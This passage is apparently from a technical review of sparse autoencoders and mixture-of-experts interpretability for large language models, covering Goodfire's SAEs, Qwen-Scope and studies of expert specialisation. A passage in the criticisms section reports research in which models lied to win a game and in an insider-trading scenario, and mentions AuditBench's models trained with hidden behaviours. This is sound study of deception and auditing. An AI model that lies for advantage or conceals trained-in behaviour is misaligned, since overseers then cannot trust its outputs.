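ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions dⱼ, so the second line is the sum b + Σ fⱼdⱼ from the first section. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

averaged over many tokens. The squared term measures reconstruction error. The other term penalises the total feature strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. Without it, an SAE with more features than h has dimensions could copy h perfectly, and no feature would need to mean anything.

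The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and it is awkward to choose. Developers can't tell in advance how many features a given λ will leave active, and the penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that ought to be active. The top-k variant removes the penalty and simply keeps the k largest values:

f = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc, k)

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

OpenAI used this method on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The k largest values are almost always positive when k is small, but some versions also apply ReLU to guarantee this, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) explains. A feature that is never among the top k gets no training signal and stays "dead". The usual remedy is a small extra loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

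Researchers usually judge an SAE by two numbers. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The normalised error is

E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Each number is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so an L0 published without an error says little about quality.

The table gives what Goodfire has published about its SAEs, with the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen-Scope for comparison.

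| Model | Total parameters | Layer | Features | Training text | Tokens | L0 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | all 40 | 32,768 or 131,072 | Qwen's pretraining data | 0.5 billion | 50 or 100 | released weights |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 50 of 80 | 65,536 (from file size) | chatbot conversations | not given | 121 | measurements, including by outsiders |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 37 of 61 | not in announcement | reasoning traces; mathematics | not given | not given | steering examples |
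| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1T | one, not named | not given | not given | 3 billion | not given | steering demonstration |

### Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire trained this SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. We can infer its width from the 4.3 GB file that Goodfire uploaded. Each feature needs 8,192 numbers in the encoder and 8,192 in the decoder, at 4 bytes each, so the file size fits 65,536 features, eight times the hidden size. Neuronpedia has a page for feature number 65,498, which is consistent with this width.

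This is narrow compared with what a closed lab can train. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, has 2.1 million features, 32 times as many, with 64 active per token. But *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used even narrower SAEs, training one with 8,192 features for every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. That is only as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, but researchers usually train SAEs because models seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

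Goodfire found clusters of features for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, the sounds and spelling of words, and abstractions about names, such as placeholders and citations. Some clusters had separate features for closely related types of behaviour, though Goodfire had not checked whether those features had different effects.

In its main steering example, Goodfire asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a pirate feature. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6, most facts were still correct, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some measurements were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude, which scored the answers for coherence and pirate style, still gave a high mark. Scoring only coherence and style can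 therefore miss serious factual errors.

Goodfire says it tested the SAE on standard measures of sparsity and reconstruction, but it published only the L0 figure. It acknowledges that its SAEs capture only part of what the model computes, and it cites early evidence that larger SAEs alone won't solve this. It also found that narrower, sparser SAEs near the middle of a model are better for steering, while wider ones nearer either end are probably better for classifying text.

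Outside researchers have made more careful measurements with the same SAE. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B and four smaller models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering them with unrelated features. For example, a model might explain how to organise a closet while a feature for culinary terms pushed it towards food. They set each feature's strength so that a judge model gave first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right", started again and gave a better answer. The rate was below 1% in every smaller model, and there were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering.

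To look for features that might be involved, the team then paired the model's answers with either the right question or a wrong one, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Holding those features at zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not reduce restarts. This is good causal evidence that the set makes a modest contribution to recovery in a 70-billion-parameter model. The result is less informative about whether SAE directions are special, because steering with contrastive vectors computed from Wikipedia text gave nearly the same recovery rate, 3.6%.

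### DeepSeek R1

In April 2025 Goodfire released the first public SAEs for a model the size of R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes two, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire trained the mathematics SAE on OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset, and the general one on its own collection of reasoning text, apparently the 27,300-row dataset r1-collect. Even at 5,000 tokens per row, that dataset would contain only about 137 million tokens, far fewer than the billions Goodfire later recommended for Kimi K2 Thinking.

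Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, because few researchers can run R1 themselves. The databases can be read on a laptop, but testing a feature by steering requires at least five H200s. The strongest examples can be misleading because a feature may respond to something broader when it is only weakly active. Goodfire replaced one of the two SAEs on 17 April because the original upload was incorrect, so anyone who downloaded it earlier needs the new version.

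Several of the features represent reasoning habits such as backtracking, where the model abandons a line of thought and tries another. Goodfire also steered R1 with a "division" feature while asking it to multiply 1,024 by 2, and with an "answer quickly" feature while asking about the meaning of life. These examples show that SAE directions can change the behaviour of a 671-billion-parameter model. Goodfire did not publish success rates over many prompts or a comparison with simpler steering vectors.

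Goodfire normally starts steering at the first token of a response, but this failed with R1. Steering had to start after the model's usual opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

Goodfire's explanation is that R1 treats this opening as part of the prompt. More than 95% of its English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", so during training the phrase was almost as predictable as the formatting around a user's message. This fits Goodfire's finding that attention sinks, which are tokens with far stronger activations than normal, appear near the end of the opening phrase in R1 but at the very start of the response in other models. It also fits the sharp changes Goodfire found in the mix of active features between the prompt with its opening phrase, the rest of the reasoning, and the final answer.

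The explanation is plausible but incomplete. If steering from the first token continues through the whole response, as it normally does, it also covers every token after the opening phrase, where steering is supposed to work. Steering the opening phrase must then somehow cancel the later effect. The steered model may write a different opening and never start reasoning normally, or the steering may disturb the attention sinks that later tokens rely on.

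A researcher could separate these possibilities by supplying the usual opening as fixed text, then steering the phrase alone, the rest alone, or both. If steering works on the rest alone but fails on both, the cause must be the activations, because the words are the same. Another easy test would use the few English traces that don't begin with "Okay,". If Goodfire is right, steering from the first token should work better in those, because they lack the usual phrase that R1 processes as part of the prompt.

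A third test could compare Llama 3.3 70B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the same model fine-tuned on R1's traces. If early steering fails only in the distilled model, training on those traces is enough to cause the problem, even without R1's size or mixture-of-experts design. This comparison fits on a single eight-GPU node.

Goodfire observed another oddity when it turned up some features in R1 too far. The output first went back to normal, and became incoherent only at still higher strengths. In most models, the output instead focuses excessively on the feature's topic and then becomes incoherent. Goodfire suggests that reasoning models learn to notice their own confusion and correct course, but it says it has not systematically investigated either oddity.

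McKenzie and colleagues' results suggest some caution about this idea. Llama 3.3 70B isn't a reasoning model, but it sometimes recovers too, so recovery alone isn't evidence of something special about reasoning training. Much of the recovery may also come from the model rereading the off-topic text in its answer. When the team gave an unsteered Llama the start of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. But the text didn't explain all of the recovery, because answers after a natural correction stayed on topic better than answers after an equally long on-topic passage under the same steering. Nobody has reported running these controls on R1. A more mundane explanation is also possible, that very strong steering sends tokens to different experts, which respond less to the feature.

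### Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire trained an SAE on 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking and found features it considered interesting, which it could turn up or down while the model was reasoning about code. Goodfire considers this important because a prompt generally changes a model's answer but not the reasoning that leads to it.

The demonstration shows that the whole process, from collecting activations to steering, can work on a trillion-parameter model, but not how well it works. Goodfire has not published the SAE's layer, width, L0 or reconstruction error, and the SAE was not among the six models on Goodfire's Hugging Face page in September 2026. Outsiders therefore can't check the features or find out whether Kimi K2 Thinking shares R1's trouble with early steering.

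### Qwen-Scope and the gap above 70 billion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen team has released far more SAEs than Goodfire, but for smaller models. *Qwen-Scope* contains 14 groups of SAEs for models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion total parameters, including two mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba Cloud says the team used half a billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data, which outsiders don't have. The SAEs have almost no dead features, but the technical report does not give their reconstruction error.

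The report concentrates on practical uses, such as checking whether a benchmark contains redundant questions. The team recorded which features were active at the last token of each question, then measured how quickly new questions stopped adding new features. Across 17 benchmarks, the resulting redundancy estimates had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those from a more compute-intensive method, testing 26 model checkpoints on subsets of the questions. Feature sets also show how benchmarks overlap. MATH, which has harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, activates 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's.

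The team also built a toxicity detector without training a classifier. They chose a few features that were active more often in toxic text than in clean text, and flagged any new text that activated one of them. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, the detector had an F1 score above 0.90 on English text, where F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were toxic. With a tenth of the 4,000 labelled examples, it kept about 99% of its full performance, averaged over the 13 languages tested. The report doesn't compare the detector with a linear probe trained on the same examples, so the benefit of using an SAE is unclear.

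Another use is to generate safety training data. For Qwen3-8B, the team identified safety-related features that the existing data did not activate and wrote new examples to activate them. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on general instructions plus various safety datasets. Accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests the model resisted and the share of harmless ones it answered.

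| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 unguided synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 feature-guided synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Alibaba Cloud claims a roughly 15-fold gain in data efficiency, apparently because accuracy was similar with 8,000 and 120,000 examples. The improvement comes entirely from fewer needless refusals. The feature-guided data made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than either of the other sets of 8,000 examples did, so the resulting model is not simply safer.

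The team also used SAEs in reinforcement learning to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. Such repetition is so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage it. The team therefore steered one answer in each group towards repetition so that training would penalise it. Repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models, including the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model's score on MGSM, a mathematics test, rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 after ordinary reinforcement learning, though its score for following instructions fell slightly. The team had first tried steering towards better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. Other experiments used language features to stop models from switching languages mid-answer.

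There is no sign of a comparable release for the larger models. As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's catalogue had SAEs for gpt-oss-20b but none for gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B or Kimi K3. It listed DeepSeek V4 Flash but named no SAEs for it. The model card *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes a different published tool for that model, a set of Jacobian lenses, which use gradients to estimate how an activation affects a layer near the output. The developer fitted them on 25 prompts of at most 128 tokens each, which takes far less compute than training an SAE. But like the logit lens, they don't learn a new list of features.

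Transcoders, a relative of SAEs, also seem to be missing at this size. A transcoder predicts a layer's feed-forward output from its input, using a few active features at a time, so it describes what the layer computes and not just what the residual stream contains. The largest mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with a transcoder so far may be Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). One of that model's MoE layers has 131,584 neurons across its experts, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features could in principle copy every neuron and learn nothing new. In practice, 15.8% of its features closely matched neurons, and these covered only a quarter of the layer's neurons.

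The compute needed for a transcoder rises with the number of experts. Kimi K2's experts each have 2,048 neurons, for a total of about 788,000 per layer, including the shared expert. A transcoder would need to be several times as wide as Goodfire's Llama SAE just to give each of a layer's neurons one feature.

### Criticisms and replies

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can reach similar errors with partly different features, so a feature may reflect the training run as well as the model. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), citing Paulo and Belrose, notes that an SAE's features are not guaranteed to be an exhaustive list. The paper treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown, which is reasonable because a probe can be useful even if another training run would have found a different one. But because the list may be incomplete, the lack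 of a deception feature in R1's SAE, for example, would not be evidence that R1 doesn't represent deception.

Goodfire's announcements don't report repeated runs for any of its three models. Its two R1 SAEs allow a partial check because both were trained on the same layer, so anyone can compare their feature directions. Close matches would suggest that those features come from the model rather than from a particular training run. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because the two SAEs were trained on different text.

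Critics also argue that simpler methods often do as well. Even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, according to the title of AxBench, a Stanford project whose SAEs Neuronpedia hosts. *Steering LLMs?* reports instead that SAEs can outperform the baselines. A probe should do at least as well as an SAE at detecting a known property, because the probe learns directly from labelled examples, while an SAE has to spread its features over everything in the activations.

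SAEs may be more useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for, or want to understand why a classifier works. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, compared SAE features with expert annotations. SAE features detected 58 clinical attributes with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with 19 for an untrained random dictionary of the same size and 5 for the model's ordinary dimensions. In this study, using the more readable SAE features did not make probes less accurate.

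The 19 attributes that random directions detected show how easily an SAE can look meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that a random projection with a matched number of active features scored about 0.74 on two probing benchmarks. Real SAEs did clearly better, but someone who saw only the 0.74 might mistake the random projection for a weak SAE. Scrambling a real SAE's decoder didn't measurably change its scores on three of the six benchmarks, because these test only the encoder. Steering uses the decoder's directions, so a good score on those three benchmarks is no evidence that a feature will steer well.

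The labels on SAE features are another weak point. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) had models play a game in which lying helped them win, and used SAEs to examine Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Features automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active while the models lied, and steering more than 100 of them did not stop the lying. In a second test, about insider trading, the activation patterns of all features together, without labels, did separate deceptive from honest answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, but they are a problem for studies that rely on such labels. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), for instance, steered deception and role-play features in Llama 3.3 70B to test whether the model's claims to be conscious were an act. It also applied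 the same steering to TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, which is a better check on the features than their labels.

Even an accurate feature may not help someone decide where to look. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an automated investigator a set of tools, including Goodfire's Llama SAE, to find behaviours they had trained into 56 models. Some tools that performed well in isolation did not improve the investigator's results.

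## What experts and routers do in mixture-of-experts models

If each expert in an MoE model had one recognisable function, researchers could follow what the model is doing by tracking its routing, even in large models for which nobody has trained an SAE.

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in, or whether they specialise at all. Some, including DeepSeek and the developers of the small open model OLMoE, have described experts specialising in subjects such as biology or programming. Others think that experts specialise in types of token, whatever the subject. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), the developers of Mixtral-8x7B found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts that processed it. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Bechet and Langlais (2025) found that experts in six popular MoE models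 favoured particular parts of speech, and that a token's route through the layers predicted its part of speech well. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.

### Why sparse routing might make neurons clearer

A neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers call this superposition. The overlaps rarely cause confusion because only a few concepts matter for any one token. But superposition also means that a single neuron may be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts, rather than monosemantic, responding to just one.

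Suppose a dense layer has 1,000 neurons for 10,000 concepts, or ten concepts per neuron. Now replace it with ten experts of 1,000 neurons each and a router that divides the concepts evenly among them. Each expert then has 1,000 neurons for 1,000 concepts and could use a separate neuron for each. If the router instead split tokens at random, every expert would still have to represent all 10,000 concepts, again ten per neuron. So any benefit depends on how the router sorts tokens as well as on the extra neurons. Herbst and colleagues cite toy-model experiments by Chaudhari and others in which superposition decreased as routing became sparser.

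### Probing single neurons

To find out whether this happens in real language models, Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, in which a probe may use only k neurons. They ranked the neurons by

aⱼ = |average of hⱼ with the concept − average of hⱼ without it|

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and gave the probe the k highest. If a probe works well with k = 1, one neuron tracks the concept. If it needs 32 or 64, the concept is spread over many.

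They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of LaTeX (such as being in a denominator), 20 properties of code and 10 simple text properties, such as containing a digit. The twelve models were six dense ones with 1 to 12 billion parameters (OLMo-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-3-3B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B and Pythia-12B) and six MoE models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. For each concept, they trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert in every layer of the MoE models, then reported the best F1 score.

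The MoE models did better in all four categories, and the gap was largest at k = 1. OLMoE-1B-7B also outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same number of total parameters but uses about seven times as many per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, not size, makes the neurons clearer. Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 6% of its experts per token, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

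These results are less convincing than they look because of how the scores were chosen. Each expert's probe was trained and tested only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert. This is defensible, because an expert's neurons have no effect on other tokens. But it leaves far fewer test tokens for each MoE probe, and the best probe is picked from a far larger number. The table assumes that the router spreads each concept's 5,000 tokens evenly and that a quarter of them are used for testing.

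| Model | Experts used per token | Probes to choose from | Test tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | n/a | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 78 |

If every probe in Qwen3-30B-A3B had a true accuracy of 90%, each would have a 0.9⁷⁸ chance, or about 1 in 3,700, of getting all 78 test tokens right. With 6,144 independent probes, one or two should get a perfect score by luck. If OLMo-7B's 32 probes, one per layer, were also 90% accurate, the best would score only about 92%. The reported differences between the models are no larger than this gap. In the plots that Herbst and colleagues published, average scores lie between roughly 0.80 and 0.95 for the three OLMo models and between roughly 0.90 and 1.00 for the MoE models.

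The trend with routing sparsity has the same problem. Sparser models tend to have more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens for each, so chance alone could produce a trend in the direction Herbst and colleagues found.

The filter can also change the balance between positive and negative examples. They started with equal numbers of each but do not describe rebalancing after removing the unrouted tokens. If a share p of the remaining tokens is positive, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when half are positive and 0.95 when 90% are. An expert that receives almost nothing but digits would therefore appear to have an excellent digit neuron, even though the router had already filtered out most of the other tokens.

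The superposition account predicts the largest gap at k = 1, but an inflated MoE score would also stand out most there, because dense models come close to the maximum score when they can use many neurons. Differences in training data also weaken the OLMo comparison, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, a study of the same two models. OLMoE trained on about twice as many tokens as OLMo-7B, and its training text contained more code and mathematics. Code and LaTeX account for 32 of the 58 concepts. The advantage on ordinary text and parts of speech suggests that training data isn't the whole explanation.

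A fairer test would pick the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, with the same number and balance of tokens for every probe. It could also divide a dense layer's neurons into blocks and give each block a filter like a router's. Until someone does this, the results support only the more limited claim that a router and a neuron together often isolate a concept well.

Even when the neurons inside experts are easy to interpret, the experts' combined output may not be. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model with 104 million parameters and an MoE model with 364 million on the same amount of text, using nearly the same computation per token. The MoE layers used 38 of 768 experts, or 5%. A language model described each of the 768 numbers in a layer's output, based on passages where that number was large, and the team tested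 the descriptions on new passages. The average specificity score was 0.375 for the dense model and 0.268 for the MoE model, even though the MoE model predicted text better. When each expert could write to only one output number, which removed the overlap between experts, the score rose to 0.523. The models are tiny, but the same problem can arise in any standard MoE model, because the layer adds up the outputs of all the chosen experts. Concepts that were separate inside the experts can then get mixed in the residual stream.

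### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also gave one-sentence labels to about 1,100 experts in selected layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they found the passages in which gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the length of its weighted output, was greatest. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a label. They then had another language model use the label to distinguish ten new passages where the expert was strongly active from ten where other experts were. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

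Some of the labels are very narrow. One expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and one in OLMoE completes rules from role-playing games. Other labels describe broader subjects, such as patents and legal documents for another OLMoE expert.

Some labels missed what an expert does. The label for one OLMoE expert described completing abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed "Answers", "jungle" and web addresses. Another label described endings in brand names and technical terms, but the expert responded to text after beginnings such as "up", "off" and "We".

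Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method under harder conditions and got much lower scores, 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE-1B-7B. Their test had 15 positive passages for every 85 negative ones, close to the share of tokens an expert in these models receives. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 with equal numbers of positive and negative passages but only 0.26 with this mix. Their positive passages also included any token the router sent to the expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues used only the strongest cases. On OLMoE, the labels did worse than a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens, which scored 0.34, and 19% of the labels scored zero. A label that describes an expert's largest contributions well may therefore describe its typical ones poorly.

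Herbst and colleagues tested whether an expert's label predicts its effect by writing prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, one expert should activate on "the" and make "room" more likely. On most matching prompts, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert, though that would happen by chance only 12.5% of the time. The control prompts, written for other experts, are less informative. The router left the tested expert out in 80% of them, but it would leave out an average expert 87.5% of the time.

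Their other argument that experts do narrow tasks rests on comparing the tokens an expert promotes with the average for its layer. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and found that, in late layers, experts looked much more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Finer clusters almost always make two distributions look more different, because broad clusters hide the differences within them, so the widening of this gap in late layers is better evidence than the gap itself.

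### Routing as a mix of fine features

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts specialise but argue that most have several unrelated specialities, which they call superposed specialisation. A layer has far fewer experts than a language has topics and constructions, so each expert must handle many. The router may do better to give an expert topics and constructions that rarely occur together than similar ones, since they interfere less when they share the expert's neurons. On this account, the neurons inside an expert can be fairly easy to interpret even though no single concept explains what the router sends there.

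Load balancing may have a similar effect. If a training batch contains only a few subjects and the model must still use all its experts evenly, it has to spread each subject over many of them. This argument is weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contained 4 million tokens and presumably covered many subjects.

To test whether each expert specializes in one subject, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs for OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b to find the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. If an expert had one subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. They fell into 10.8 clusters on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 for randomly chosen features. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than chance would predict, but they are far from covering a single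 subject. One expert, for example, responds both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

This measure may exaggerate the mixture, because each feature could belong to only one expert. If several experts shared a subject, each would get only some of the subject's features, and other features would fill the rest of its list. But explanations written from these features also predicted routing better than the alternatives. On gpt-oss-20b they scored 0.49, compared with 0.42 for explanations based directly on the passages sent to each expert, though 0.49 still leaves a lot of routing unexplained. On OLMoE they scored 0.60.

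Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, looked at what routers can read. A router's scores are R h, where R has one row per expert. Any part of the residual stream h at right angles to all those rows has no effect on the scores, so h splits exactly into a part the router can see and a part it can't:

h = h_visible + h_blind, with R h_blind = 0

In DeepSeek-V3, the visible part has at most 256 of the 7,168 dimensions.

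Ye and colleagues applied this to six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy, as expected, but the next layer's with only about 35%. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert with 65% to 75% accuracy. Each router therefore seems to sort tokens by a different criterion, which the model computes from information in the previous router's blind part. In the middle layers, information about the language, the exact token and its position was mostly in the blind part. This is evidence against the simplest token-type view, though part of speech, which describes a token's role, could still affect routing.

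They then grouped tokens by their whole route through several layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took visibly different routes when it was used in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day. In gpt-oss-20b, they tracked each token's top expert at each of nine middle layers, using about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. The tokens that shared one route included "overseas" and two Chinese words for it.

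With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible nine-layer routes. Tokens that share a route must have had similar activations at nine layers in a row, so their similar meanings are not surprising. Comparing clusters is more informative. Groups of ten tokens clustered by the part of the activation the router can detect contained 4.3 different tokens on average, while groups clustered by the part it cannot detect contained 1.1. At least 95% of each kind were interpretable. The routers therefore respond to something more general than the word itself. Routes are worth studying as well as single experts, but a route is a much finer description, so studying routes requires far more text.

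### Neurons for a subject, spread over mixed experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for subject specialisation among neurons instead of experts. They measured a neuron's importance for a set of texts as

I = √(Σ (p · a)²) × ‖w‖

where a is the neuron's activation on a token, p is the weight the router gives its expert (zero if the router did not choose it), and w is the vector through which the neuron affects the layer's output. The sum runs over all tokens in the texts.

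The team used texts covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code to select the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. When two samples came from the same group of texts, 58% to 74% of the selected neurons were the same. When they came from different groups, the overlap was only 15% to 24%. Random selections would overlap by 6.25%.

These neurons were concentrated in certain experts but not confined to them. When the team selected only the top 1%, a tenth of the experts contained 53% to 84% of a subject's neurons. The choice of experts didn't explain all the overlap between the two samples, because many of the same neurons were also selected within each expert. This within-expert overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected by chance, given the number of neurons selected in each expert.

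Zhou and colleagues then took the neurons they had selected for only one group of texts and found the experts in which those neurons were over-represented. These experts made up 13% to 23% of the total and held 66% to 83% of those neurons. Routers also sent them a larger share of tokens from that group's texts than from other texts. The difference was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 3.7 points in the older Qwen1.5-MoE. Most experts contained neurons for several subjects.

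This explains why both sides of the dispute could find support. A researcher who counts tokens will find experts that favour medicine, while one who examines everything such an expert does will find that it does many other things too. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about studies in which other researchers deleted half a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, or switched refusals on and off with a small set of experts. These experts contribute to coding or refusing, but they may also have other functions.

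The neurons identified for a subject depend partly on the format of the text. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same content shared 35% of their neurons on average, while samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. A set of "medical" neurons identified from exam questions may therefore miss many of those that matter when the model writes medical advice.

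Some evidence suggests that MoE models rely heavily on the same small group of experts for every subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that a small "standing committee" of experts in three MoE models received most of the routing weight across the subjects of the MMLU exam. This is evidence against the view that these models are made up of subject specialists, though the other experts could still specialise.

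### Models above 100 billion parameters

Most of these findings come from models far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, though two studies used larger models than the others. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether routing depends on meaning, and *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared routing across subjects. The table lists the MoE models in each study by total parameters.

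| Study | MoE models | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| Mankash and colleagues | own model (0.36B) | layer outputs |
| Lasy and colleagues | OLMoE (7B), gpt-oss-20b (21B) | features that predict routing |
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE (7B), gpt-oss-20b (21B), ERNIE-4.5 (21B), Qwen3 (30B), GLM-4.7-Flash (30B), Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | single neurons; labels for experts in three of the models |
| Zhou and colleagues | OLMoE (7B), Qwen1.5-MoE (14B), Qwen3 (30B), GLM-4.7-Flash (30B), Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 (35B each) | sets of neurons |
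| Ye and colleagues | six models (7B to 106B) | what routers can read; routes in two smaller models |
| Olson and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B), Mixtral-8x7B (47B), Llama 4 Scout (109B), Mixtral-8x22B (141B), Llama 4 Maverick (400B), DeepSeek R1 (671B) | routing and word meaning |
| *DBES* | Qwen3 (30B, two versions), Qwen3-235B (235B), GLM-4.6 (355B), DeepSeek R1 (671B) | routing and subject |

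The evidence for five claims about experts comes only from models with fewer than 50 billion parameters: experts have clearer neurons than dense layers, sparser routing makes those neurons clearer still, one sentence can describe an expert, each expert responds to a mix of unrelated features, and each subject has its own neurons. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 for lack of GPU memory but expect their findings to apply to it because its routing is similarly sparse.

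Repeating their probes on DeepSeek-V3 would require more data as well as a larger machine. The model has 14,848 routed experts, and 5,000 tokens per concept would leave about 39 test tokens for each expert, making it even more likely that one scores highest by chance. To give the average expert 5,000 tokens per concept, researchers would need 160,000 tokens per concept, or 9.3 million for all 58 concepts. At the speed Goodfire reached on Kimi K2 Thinking, one node would process these in about 11 minutes. The neuron activations would fill about 18 TB at 16 bits, although researchers could process one layer at a time.

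Olson and colleagues' first experiment used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in sentences about carrying camping gear and about sound carrying over water. They asked each model to define the word and started its answer for it, ending with the word itself. Any difference in routing at that word therefore had to come from the context. They measured the similarity between two sets of experts as

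score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the number of experts in common, k is the number used per token, N is the number available, and k²/N is the overlap expected by chance. For DeepSeek R1, chance gives 0.25 of an expert. If two tokens share five of their eight experts, the score is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25), or 0.61.

In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences (p < 0.001). The second experiment kept the sentence and changed the word, for example replacing "glorious" with "splendid" or "notable". All six models used more of the same experts for the closer synonym (p < 0.0001). The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

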